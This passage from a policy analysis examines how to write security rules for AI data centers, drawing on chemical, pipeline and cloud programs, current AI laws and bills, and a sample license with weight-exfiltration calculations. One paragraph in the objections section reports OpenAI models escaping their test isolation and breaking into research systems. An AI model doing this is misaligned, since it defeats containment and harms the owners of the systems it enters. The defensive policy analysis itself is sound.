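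Finally, the 90 days are useful only if someone notices the theft within that time. The regulator could have testers start a slow, harmless transfer without telling the security staff, then record how long it takes someone to notice and stop it. A few such exercises at each site would replace the invented 5 percent in the table with a measured figure, though it would apply only to thieves about as careful as the testers.

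The 90-day rule would still cover only one kind of theft. At 1 megabit a second, a thief could send out a training secret that fits into 10 kilobytes in less than a tenth of a second. A thief who already has an encrypted backup could send out its key just as quickly. The rule also cannot stop a competitor from training an imitation on the model's answers.

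## How quickly each kind of standard can be revised

When a site's equipment or its attackers change, its security obligations may have to change too. How long that takes depends on how quickly an agency or Congress can amend the rule's text, officials can update their guidance on what they will accept, and each site can amend its own plan and, under a program like CFATS, get the new version approved.

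Suppose the chlorine plant moved its inventory records from an office server to a cloud service in 2012. The CFATS rule required facilities to "deter cyber sabotage", which covers a cloud service as well as a server, so it did not need amending. But the guidance, from 2009, was out of date, and officials later named cloud computing as one reason to review it. The plant's approved plan was also out of date because it still described the office server, so an inspector following it would have checked the lock on a room that no longer held the records.

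### The chemical program's guidance and text

GAO reported in May 2020 that officials had not reviewed or updated the 2009 guidance in more than ten years. Its drafters had written that they would probably update it periodically, but the program had no documented process for doing so. In 2014 DHS compared the guidance with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used set of voluntary practices, and found no significant gaps. It suggested considering two additions, on removable media and on controlling changes to a system's configuration, but had not issued a new edition by 2020.

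The program did write newer handbooks and procedures for its inspectors, so an owner who prepared from the 2009 guidance could have faced an inspector working from more recent documents.

The old guidance probably mattered most to small companies. Three of the five industry associations that GAO interviewed said it gave facilities a helpful baseline, while two said their larger members had moved to other standards. GAO did not show that the old guidance made any facility less secure. The program's inspections were unlikely to reveal such a problem, because inspectors never tried to break into a facility's network, for fear of disrupting it, and a facility could refuse even to demonstrate that a security measure worked.

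CISA later adopted a review process, with immediate warnings about new vulnerabilities, quarterly updates and longer reviews of major guidance. GAO's five other recommendations, on training and staffing, were still open when the program lapsed, and GAO closed them as no longer valid.

Brian Harrell, a former CISA official whose job included overseeing the program, called its cybersecurity standards "lackluster" in HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. Harrell said the program still didn't sufficiently account for insiders or drones, despite "staff stretching loose interpretations of compliance," and thought the industry loved it partly because its standards never matured.

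The criticism about insiders is only partly fair, since the 18 standards covered insider sabotage and background checks from the start. The criticism about drones is more convincing, because the fences and ditches that DHS suggested don't stop aircraft. An inspector could read "secure and monitor the perimeter" as including the air above the site, but the owner would have no written guidance on what protection was enough, and the next inspector might read the standard differently.

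DHS did try to revise the rule itself. In August 2014, DHS (2014) invited comments on nearly all of it, including whether to change the 18 standards or the list of chemicals. The revision then moved slowly, according to the department's regulatory agendas, including DHS (2016), DHS (2022) and DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2023).

| Date | Progress of the revision |
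|---|---|
| **August 2014** | DHS asks for comments |
| **2016** | DHS lists the revision as a rule it is preparing to propose |
| **2019** | DHS moves it to "long-term actions" |
| **June 2020** | CISA publishes a review of the program's costs and asks for comments on it |
| **January 2021** | CISA asks for comments on dropping certain explosives from the list |
| **August 2022** | The revision is still a long-term action |
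| **February 2023** | It is back among the rules that DHS is preparing to propose |
| **April 2023** | CISA sends a draft to the White House for review |
| **July 2023** | The program's authority lapses |
| **January 2025** | The White House announces the draft's withdrawal |

After ten years and five months, DHS had not published a proposed rule. During that work, CISA found that the program had cost 83 percent less than DHS estimated in 2007. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Technical Amendments* (2021) made only technical and editorial corrections to the existing regulation.

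The draft may have been withdrawn for reasons unrelated to its merits. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Announces Withdrawal of CFATS NPRM* (2025) counted 15 withdrawals from White House review in two weeks and suggested that the outgoing administration was removing documents that its successor would block. By then the program also had no authority to enforce a new rule.

The broad standards could remain usable despite this delay, because "deter cyber sabotage" means much the same in 2025 as in 2007. The list of chemicals was harder to update because DHS had put it, with fixed amounts, in the text of the rule, which is the slowest place to make changes. CISA's *Removal of Certain Explosive Chemicals From the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2021) covered only the possible removal of some entries, and even that became part of the larger revision and never took effect.

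Yet the same department wrote the prescriptive list of 157 measures for its expedited program in about five months, because Congress had given it 180 days. A deadline and a simple procedure for making changes seem to matter more than the kind of standard, since even flexible guidance can go a decade without revision.

### The pipeline directives

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines until May 2021, when a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company interrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast. According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), within three weeks of the attack TSA had ordered the most critical pipeline companies to report incidents and assess their own weaknesses, and on July 19 it ordered them to carry out a range of specific security measures.

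TSA could act this quickly because it has emergency power to issue directives without asking for public comment. A directive lasts up to 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it, as the board did here.

Some of the measures were poorly suited to pipelines. SecurityWeek's *Updated TSA Pipeline Cybersecurity Requirements Offer More Flexibility* reported that one rule required companies to reset the passwords on all their industrial systems within a fairly short time. Resetting passwords is far harder on the equipment that controls pumps and valves than on office computers, and critics warned that applying office rules to such equipment could cause disruptions and safety problems. The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism* quoted Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, as saying that TSA had "screwed this up".

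Companies could ask to use an equivalent alternative measure, and TSA received more than 380 requests. It brought in extra staff to process them, according to Nextgov's *TSA Implements 'Surge Team' to Allow Pipeline Industry Flexibility on Security Directives* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that no company had notified TSA of an operational disruption caused by the directive. The critics may have exaggerated the danger, or companies may have asked for exceptions before any disruption occurred.

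TSA replaced the specific measures in July 2022, almost exactly a year after issuing them. The new directive requires four outcomes: separating industrial systems from office networks, controlling access, monitoring continuously, and installing security updates in time. Much of the directive is management-based, although TSA (2022) called these measures "performance-based". Each company writes a plan for achieving the outcomes, gets TSA's approval, follows the plan and assesses its own measures. For passwords, the plan now only has to include a schedule for resetting them.

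After the change, companies had 90 days to submit a plan and had to keep following the 2021 measures until TSA approved it. TSA had no deadline for its decision, so companies had no fixed date for moving to the performance standard.

TSA has since reissued the directive about once a year. TSA (2023) began requiring companies to assess all their security measures every three years. Another version followed TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) and took effect in May 2025. Dragos' summary of that version, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), still lists network separation, access control and monitoring, so the main outcomes have needed little revision.

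The plans are slower to change. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that companies must submit changes to their plans for approval. TSA estimates that each update takes five people two weeks, or 400 hours in total, according to PolicyRisk's *TSA Renews Pipeline Security Paperwork, the Least Thrilling Pipeline Update* (2025).

A permanent rule has taken much longer than the directives. TSA asked for ideas in November 2022, in *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2022). Three years later it was still relying on the directives, issued under emergency authority. TSA could revise its requirements quickly partly because it skipped public comment, when someone might have warned it about the passwords.

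### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP, the federal government's program for approving cloud services, changed because approval was so slow that providers had often changed their services before it was granted. Its fixed requirements come from SP 800-53, and a typical provider had to explain in writing how it met more than 300 controls. Assessors and officials then read the explanations, and approval could take a year or more.

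In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced a new approach, FedRAMP 20x. Providers show that they meet a shorter set of "key security indicators", using evidence that their systems produce automatically as far as possible. For example, a provider might supply a current machine-generated list of accounts without two-step login instead of a paragraph about its login policy. The first pilot approvals came within months, but they were for low-impact services, which are the easiest cases. They are therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to approve a data center holding valuable model weights.

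FedRAMP also began to let providers make many significant changes by giving notice instead of waiting for permission. The pipeline directive, by contrast, gave companies more freedom in writing their plans but still required approval to change them. A rule like FedRAMP's for data centers would speed up changes to each site's own plan.

Automatic evidence can miss problems because a script can only check what somebody thought to measure. For example, a provider might report every day that all its known accounts have two-step login while an attacker uses an account missing from the list.

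### Chips, buildings and attackers

Some parts of an AI data center change much faster than others. Nvidia now releases a new generation of accelerators about once a year. If a regulator described one generation's security features in a rule and took as long to revise it as DHS spent on CFATS, the description would be about ten generations old by the time it was revised, compared with about one generation for a directive reissued every year.

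For walls, though, a rule that rarely changes is an advantage. Suppose a data center takes two years to design and build and then operates for 20. If the regulator changed the required wall construction every year, the specification could change twice before the building opened. The owner would have to rebuild new walls or ask for an exemption, and other owners might put off building until the rule stopped changing. The regulator should get the specification right early, since a better one in year three will mostly help buildings that don't exist yet.

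Attackers' tools can change faster than either kind of standard. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

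A seven-month jump is a problem for a regulator that revises its assumptions once a year. Suppose the regulator had expected attackers to gain a certain ability in November and told sites to prepare by October. If attackers instead gained it in April, the sites would be unprepared for up to six months, even if they all met the deadline. The actual gap might be shorter, because Anthropic had restricted the model and attackers might not have had anything as good.

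The finding bears most directly on security updates. Once a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was, and a model that is good at exploiting known flaws shortens the time they need. If a rule gives sites 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 40 to exploit the flaw, a site that follows the rule is safe. If attackers come to need only five days, the same site could be exposed for 25 days. The pipeline directive's wording, "in a timely manner", wouldn't need amending, but someone would still have to tell operators that 30 days was now too long.

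### Four hundred reviews a year

Now suppose that a regulator approves plans for 100 AI data centers, and that each site makes four changes a year that it must report, such as installing a new kind of accelerator or opening a new link to another site. If officials have to approve every change,

100 sites × 4 changes = 400 reviews a year.

In early 2013 the chemical program expected to approve 30 to 40 plans a month, or 360 to 480 a year, while thousands of others waited. The AI regulator would therefore need about as much capacity as that program had then just to keep existing plans up to date, before reviewing any new sites. In 2014 the program averaged 85 approvals a month, and the AI regulator would need about 40 percent of that capacity for the same work.

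The pipeline program suggests that four changes a year is a reasonable assumption. TSA now counts about 100 companies under its directive. If the number was similar in 2021, the 380 requests for alternative measures came to nearly four per company in about a year.

An amendment should be quicker to review than a whole plan, but most amendments at an AI data center would need a computer specialist, and the chemical program had very few. In July 2019 it had 136 inspectors in the field but only two expert cyber analysts at headquarters, with a third post vacant. CFATS officials estimated that only 4 percent of facilities, about 130 of 3,300, relied heavily on computers to control or protect their chemicals. That was 65 facilities per analyst. Every AI data center would belong in that group. If two analysts shared the 400 reviews and did nothing else, each would have about a day and a quarter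 per review.

The changes would also cluster, because many operators buy new accelerators at about the same time. If all 100 sites reported a new accelerator model in one month and the regulator could review 33 changes a month, the last site would wait about three months. While waiting, its operator would have to leave expensive chips idle or run them outside its approved plan.

Operators would also have a heavy load. If an AI operator's plan took as long to update as a pipeline company's, which TSA estimates at 400 hours, four updates would take each operator 1,600 hours a year. Those amendments alone would take twice as long as all the paperwork for TSA's pipeline security reviews and this directive, which TSA estimates at 80,231 hours for 100 respondents, or about 800 each.

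Reducing the number of reviews would help more than speeding them up. The regulator could require advance approval only for changes that might weaken the protection of the weights, and accept notice of the rest. If one change in four needed approval and officials checked a random tenth of the others, they would do 130 reviews instead of 400, made up of 100 approvals and 30 checks. However, a bad change could stay in place until somebody happened to check it.

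An operator could also write its plan so that ordinary upgrades don't require an amendment. Instead of naming an accelerator model, the plan could allow any accelerator that runs only signed code and passes a specified test. The regulator would then have to make sure that the test is still a good one, but it could do that once for all 100 sites.

### When one list is faster than a hundred plans

Encryption is an example of when a central decision is better than separate plans. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published papers that included a new attack on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, found that the attack did not break the two US standards built on these methods. The panel expected the attack to improve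 but still advised organizations to keep moving to the new cryptography. On December 3, NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

The same week, US officials urged a faster move away from older encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as The Record reported in December.

An operator reading this news would learn that it should stop using the old encryption methods sooner, and that researchers were finding better attacks on the kind of mathematics behind the new ones. The operator could not evaluate the unpublished discoveries. If each of 100 sites had to choose its own encryption and defend the choice in its plan, officials would have to judge 100 arguments on a question that few operators were equipped to answer.

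The regulator could instead require every site to use methods on a current government list. How much time this saves depends on the work that follows the decision:

time to fix a site = time to decide + time waiting for approval + time to install.

If updating the list takes a week, writing an amended plan takes two weeks, and officials can approve 40 plans a month, the last of 100 sites waits about 11 weeks for approval.

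| | Last site finished with a central list | Last site finished with separate plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Software update, one week to install** | 2 weeks | 14 weeks |
| **New encryption hardware, six months to install** | 27 weeks | 39 weeks |

The list saves 12 weeks in both rows, which is most of the delay for a software update but less than a third of the delay for new hardware. For hardware, sites would gain more from buying equipment that can switch methods through a software update. The regulator could require such equipment in advance without knowing which method will fail.

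A central list works well for encryption because the right answer is nearly the same at every site and a few specialists know it best. The pipeline password rule failed because it was sensible for office computers but poor for industrial controls. However, if a method on a central list has a hidden flaw, every site that chose it is exposed at once. Allowing two methods based on different mathematics, and using both together for the most valuable data, would reduce this risk.

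The list also has to be in a document that officials can change quickly. CFATS also had a central list of chemicals, but DHS spent years considering changes that it never made. The rule could require sites to follow the current list, and could specify who maintains it, how much warning operators get and what happens in an emergency.

### What changes slowly enough for a fixed rule

A requirement can safely go into a fixed rule if the thing it describes will last longer than the regulator takes to amend the rule. If amendments take ten years, as the CFATS experience suggests they can, a fixed rule can safely cover little besides the building, though it could cover more if amendments took one year.

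| Part of the site | How quickly it changes | Where the requirement fits best |
|---|---|---|
| **Walls, vestibules, shielding and cable routes** | Rarely, once built | Fixed measures in the rule's text |
| **Device that limits outgoing data** | Every several years | A fixed duty to have one; the permitted rate in a table that officials can update |
| **Encryption** | Usually over years, occasionally within weeks | A central list |
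| **Accelerators and their networks** | About yearly | Published tests that any new equipment must pass |
| **Firmware and other software** | Weeks or days | A required outcome, with deadlines that officials can shorten |
| **Location of the weights** | Hours | Approval of sites in advance, then immediate notice of each copy |

The draft SL5 standard roughly follows this division, since it sets its most exact values for doors, walls and encryptors. Encryptors are a doubtful fit, because the requirement for two in series could stay unchanged for a long time, but the approved encryption methods inside them may not.

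Even the requirements in the top rows need a way to allow exceptions. If an architect found a better way to block radio signals, a regulator that takes ten years to amend its text would otherwise have to refuse it. An equivalence route is practical here because an owner would seldom need it more than once per building. If 20 new sites a year each proposed one substitute for a wall or a door, officials would judge 20 cases, compared with the 400 that could come from approving every change to the equipment inside.

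## Current rules and proposals, and how they combine the two approaches

As of December 2026, laws on advanced AI in the United States mostly require developers to write, publish and follow a plan for protecting their models. They don't specify which security measures developers must use or what result those measures must achieve. Europe has added a list of measures, and several American proposals would have the government set binding standards.

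| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main demand | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Management-based |
| **New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315** | Start in January 2027 | Much the same, plus audits in Illinois from 2028 | Management-based |
| **EU code of practice** | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Choose which attackers to withstand, then apply listed measures or equivalents | Mixed |
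| **US chip export framework of January 2025** | Withdrawn | Meet set security conditions to install many chips abroad | Mostly prescriptive |
| **US defense procurement framework** | Ordered by Congress in December 2025 | Meet security terms in military AI contracts | Risk-based |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft | Meet safety standards set by the government | Depends on the standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Bill | Get approval before releasing a model | Licensing |
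| **FRONTIER Act** | Bill | Have an outside organization assess the developer's safeguards | Management-based |

### Published plans under the state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow its own framework.

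The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to a July 2026 alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Suppose one developer promises in its published framework that two people will approve every copy of its weights, while another promises "industry-standard access controls." If an employee at each company copies the weights alone, the first company has clearly broken its promise, but the second may not have. These laws may therefore encourage vague wording, although a vague framework could also deter customers. Under CFATS, DHS could at least reject a plan that was too weak.

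*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), similarly complains that no current law, including the three state laws, requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The lack of this requirement may be why the state laws passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research center CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

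Another gap in California's reporting duty is that the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer may therefore not have to report a theft in which someone copies the weights and quietly uses them. A regulator trying to learn from thefts and near misses would need a broader definition.

The state laws also apply to developers rather than buildings, so a company that owned the serving site and only rented it to the developer would have no duties under them.

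### The European goal, list and equivalence route

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. On its own, this requirement is close to a general duty. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can comply.

A developer that signs the code starts by setting a "security goal," which identifies the attackers its defenses are meant to stop. The goal has to include insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any other attackers the developer expects. Defending against the first two groups roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. A company with one of the world's best models should surely expect attacks from foreign intelligence agencies as well, but the code leaves that judgment to the company.

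The code then lists measures developers should take: keep a register of every place that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, restrict physical access to the machines, and check the backgrounds of people who could reach the weights. The code exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download. This threshold rises as public models improve, so officials don't have to keep revising it.

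For most of the listed measures, the code also lets a developer substitute another that achieves the same objective. For example, a developer with a site in a country that restricts background checks might instead make sure that nobody works alone near the weights. The developer chooses the substitute and explains it in documents for the EU's AI Office, which can object later.

TSA took the opposite approach with pipelines and had to process more than 380 requests for alternative measures. The European approach avoids those requests, but a weak substitute can stay in place until the AI Office examines it closely. There is little experience with the European approach because the Commission gained its powers to evaluate models and fine their providers only in August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month.

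### Export conditions and military contracts

The Commerce Department's withdrawn export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came closer to a mandatory checklist for data centers. Cloud companies that wanted standing permission to install large numbers of American chips abroad had to meet security conditions that drew on FedRAMP's strictest baseline for cloud services. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the department announced plans to rescind it.

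As a result, nobody learned whether the conditions worked. Their advantage was that a government can attach conditions to a chip sale even where its inspectors have no authority. But a buyer that already has the chips may have less reason to keep meeting the conditions, unless it needs more chips or repairs.

The remaining federal duties mostly concern who is involved in a site. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm alert, lists foreign investment reviews, a Justice Department program that restricts foreign access to certain data, and export controls. It advises operators to check who their customers are and how they will use the chips. A site could do all of this without securing its physical entrances.

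Military purchasing may produce more specific requirements. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a risk-based framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys, and to write the requirements into contracts. The White House had separately called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use. *Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the think tank American Security Project, found that the government had not yet produced the standards for these data centers.

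### Bills in Congress and an unpublished framework

Each of the three bills in the table would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two rely on independent organizations. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest but criticize the 18-month delay before most of its measures would take effect.

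The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. In its July version, an outside organization would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Two such organizations could disagree about what is "acceptable," just as two CFATS inspectors could disagree about what is "very low," and a developer might then hire the more lenient organization.

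That version also sorted developers into tiers, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The first tier covered developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The second covered developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company that only runs other people's models could hold their full weights and fall outside both tiers, because it trains nothing.

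Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would give AI companies a general duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Combining this duty with a power to act in advance makes sense, since a penalty imposed after model weights have been taken does not recover them.

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The government can ask participating developers for access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to selected "trusted partners." *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the government finalized its testing framework in August but did not publish it. The order describes the scheme as voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it de facto licensing.

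Secrecy may be reasonable for a test that developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but it would work badly for building requirements, because an architect can't design a wall to a standard that only officials have read. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the separate problem that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It suggests that federally funded research centers check the work.

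### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to choose between vague and specific requirements. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might prescribe a particular test. The paper recommends that governments start mainly with principles, closely monitor how developers comply, and quickly build expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time.

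They make this case for frontier AI in general, arguing that its risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers know more than regulators. They also assume that regulators are better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed rules for it.

Schuett and colleagues put security controls, including those for model weights, "somewhere in the middle of the spectrum." Such controls are complex and depend on the details of each system, and it is unclear which AI-specific attacks are feasible or which defenses work. But national security specialists know a lot about stopping spies, and Schuett and colleagues think this is why experts have been able to write fairly prescriptive guidelines for AI security, such as RAND's. Regulators and standards bodies could draw on the same expertise. For tests of a model's dangerous abilities, Schuett and colleagues would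 leave more of the detail to developers, who know best how to get the most out of their models.

Some parts of a data center need prescriptive rules and others need performance-based ones, even if a position between the two seems right on average. A regulator could prescribe how the walls are built now and keep the requirement to detect manipulated training data general.

Some of Schuett and colleagues' assumptions also fit data centers poorly. DHS wrote 157 specific measures in about five months but took years to review its queue of individual plans, so judging plans is not always easier than writing rules. They also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. This may be true of a company with billions of dollars and a large legal department, but the cloud site's owner may not develop AI at all. They say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their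 assumptions are wrong, which suggests giving data centers more fixed rules, and earlier, than they propose for frontier AI as a whole.

### Phases, critical infrastructure and hazard levels

IAPS recommends a security standard whose later phases would have to protect against foreign states. It argues that companies will otherwise spend too little on security, because a theft also harms national security and competitors. Governments could use the standard in purchasing and export terms, and companies could use it to show insurers and investors how secure they are.

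Phasing in requirements works better for software, which an operator can upgrade later, than for buildings, which are expensive to alter. The first phase should therefore include any features required in the last phase that are hard to add later, or at least leave space for them.

The American Security Project wants the government to designate AI data centers as the 17th critical infrastructure sector. CISA and NIST would then publish minimum cybersecurity standards that vary with a site's size, the sensitivity of its work, and the power and water systems it shares. The organization also points out that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. Federal rules do require these checks for some government work.

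It would limit the new sector to large sites, using the threshold in a 2025 executive order on permits, which covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. The training campus would qualify, but the serving site, which holds the same weights, would not because it uses 30 megawatts.

Official status as critical infrastructure would give the industry a lead agency, but it may not create binding duties. Chemicals are one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, yet DHS could not impose security requirements on chemical plants after the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) lapsed. Congress would probably have to authorize binding requirements separately.

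*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, November 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. It is addressed to the president, who can often act faster than Congress. But a later president can usually reverse such actions, as happened to the export framework within four months.

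*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned November document, proposes a common scale of hazard levels for models, with required safeguards at each level. NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies would publish the scale within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

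Biosafety levels, one of the document's examples, are a good comparison. A laboratory's level depends mainly on which germs it handles and how it uses them, much as a data center's theft tier should depend on the weights it holds. The levels also combine risk assessment with specific equipment. At the third of the four levels, people enter through two self-closing doors. But the framework doesn't specify whether its own safeguards would be prescribed measures or required results, so it gives more guidance on sorting models than on writing the requirements.

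In August, ARI (2026) also proposed government examiners. It would add accredited private verifiers only once there is a strong market of verifiers that can resist capture by the companies they check. This order seems sensible, though CFATS shows how long an agency can take to find enough qualified staff.

### Objections to mandatory rules

Most of the critics want some rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing, and wants a single federal law that overrides them. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition instead asks Congress for a federal minimum that states can exceed.

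Londono has a point about buildings. A developer can change a document for each state, but a company with sites in three states would not want three specifications for the same wall. A common specification would avoid that problem and still let states require more reporting or more frequent audits.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet and will take several years to develop. If a law required audits next year, companies might hire whoever was available and call the result an audit. The White House has already set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

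This objection is weaker for some parts of physical security. Inspectors can already measure a door or time a guard's response, so a regulator could set requirements for both while it waits for better ways to test the models.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how government action took two leading American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. Rasser wants options between inaction and a shutdown. A data center license would also need such options, especially if hospitals depend on the site.

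Companies are also asking for some mandatory security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, and the services that host models, to secure the systems they control. The proposal followed an incident in which OpenAI's models, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. The request is broad enough to leave companies a lot of freedom, but the incident is a good reason for outsiders to test whether the isolation holds.

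### A license for the three example sites

A license could combine these approaches for the training campus, the serving site and the cloud site. The campus and the serving site are in the top tier for theft because they hold the developer's best weights. The cloud site is in the bottom tier for theft but the top tier for disruption, because the hospitals and the payments company rely on it. The numbers below are illustrative.

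| Condition | Sites | Failure it guards against | Burden it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed:** two-door vestibules at every server hall entrance | All | An intruder follows an employee inside | Minor in a new building; an existing hall may have to close for the work |
| **Fixed:** a management network separate from customers and the internet | All | An attacker uses the network to take over every server | Extra equipment and slower remote repairs |
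| **Fixed:** clearing accelerator memory between customers | All | One customer reads another's leftover data | Idle time |
| **Fixed:** reporting thefts and near misses within 72 hours | All | The regulator never learns which defenses fail | Staff time, and possible embarrassment |
| **Outcome:** stolen weights need at least 90 days to leave over the network | Campus and serving site | A theft finishes before anyone notices | A tight limit on outgoing data |
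| **Outcome:** guards stop test intruders before they leave with a storage server | Campus and serving site | The alarm works but the guards arrive too late | More guards and several unannounced exercises a year |
| **Outcome:** essential services restart elsewhere within an hour in a live test | Cloud site | An untested backup fails when hospitals need it | Spare capacity, and some risk during each test |
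| **Equivalence route** | All | A requirement blocks a better or more practical defense | The owner has to prove the substitute works, and officials have to judge it |
| **Reapproval trigger** | All | The license describes a site that has since changed | Some changes have to wait |

The fixed minimum could use NIST's controls once the agency's drafts become a standard. Officials could approve this part by reviewing a form, as in the chemical program's expedited route, but they should visit the site within weeks rather than a year.

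Its running costs need not be high. If each of the cloud site's 4,000 accelerators changes customers ten times a day, and clearing the memory takes a minute each time, the site loses about 667 of its 96,000 daily accelerator-hours. That is 0.7 percent of its capacity, worth about $1,300 a day at $2 per accelerator-hour.

The 90-day rule is much harder for the serving site to meet. The developer's weights take up 2 terabytes, and the regulator tells everyone to assume a thief can compress them 16-fold, to 125 gigabytes. For a copy that size to take 90 days to leave, a site can send out only about 1.4 gigabytes a day. The campus might manage this, since it only trains models. The serving site has to send out about 6 gigabytes a day even if it compresses its customers' answers as heavily as Rinberg and colleagues did, so the stolen copy could leave in 21 days.

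The serving site therefore needs the equivalence route, and could make up for the shorter time by noticing thefts sooner. With the earlier example's 5 percent daily chance of noticing, a thief who takes 90 days has about a 1 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. If the thief takes only 21 days, the site needs a daily chance of about 20 percent to keep that figure at 1 percent (0.8^21 ≈ 0.01).

The regulator can check this with two unannounced test transfers on different days. If the daily chance of noticing were 20 percent or less, staff would catch each transfer on its first day no more than 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Catching both that quickly would be fairly good evidence that the chance is higher than 20 percent, at least for thieves no more careful than the testers. A site that only just reached 20 percent would usually fail, so the operator would need a much better detection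 system than the minimum.

Approval of that substitute should end if its assumptions change. Suppose researchers show that thieves can compress weights 32-fold. The rule would already require the campus to halve its outgoing limit. At the serving site, a copy of the weights could leave in about 10 days, and staff would need roughly a 36 percent chance of noticing the theft each day. The site would have to pass a harder test or send out less data.

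An operator would also need reapproval to open a new link out of the area that holds the weights or to change who can adjust the data limit. To install accelerators that pass a published test, it would only have to give notice. If the serving site had to keep 15,000 new accelerators idle for a month while officials reviewed its paperwork, the lost computing time would cost it about $21.6 million.

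Bringing in more sensitive weights would always require approval first. A developer that ran short of capacity for a weekend would have to reserve space at a more secure site or turn customers away. The approval requirement may be the most expensive condition in the license, but without it the developer could avoid the other theft protections by moving the weights.

The regulator would also need penalties short of closing a site. If the cloud site failed its backup test, revoking its license would cut off the hospitals that the test was meant to protect. The regulator could instead bar the site from taking on new essential services, fine it for each week of delay, and repeat the test after a month.
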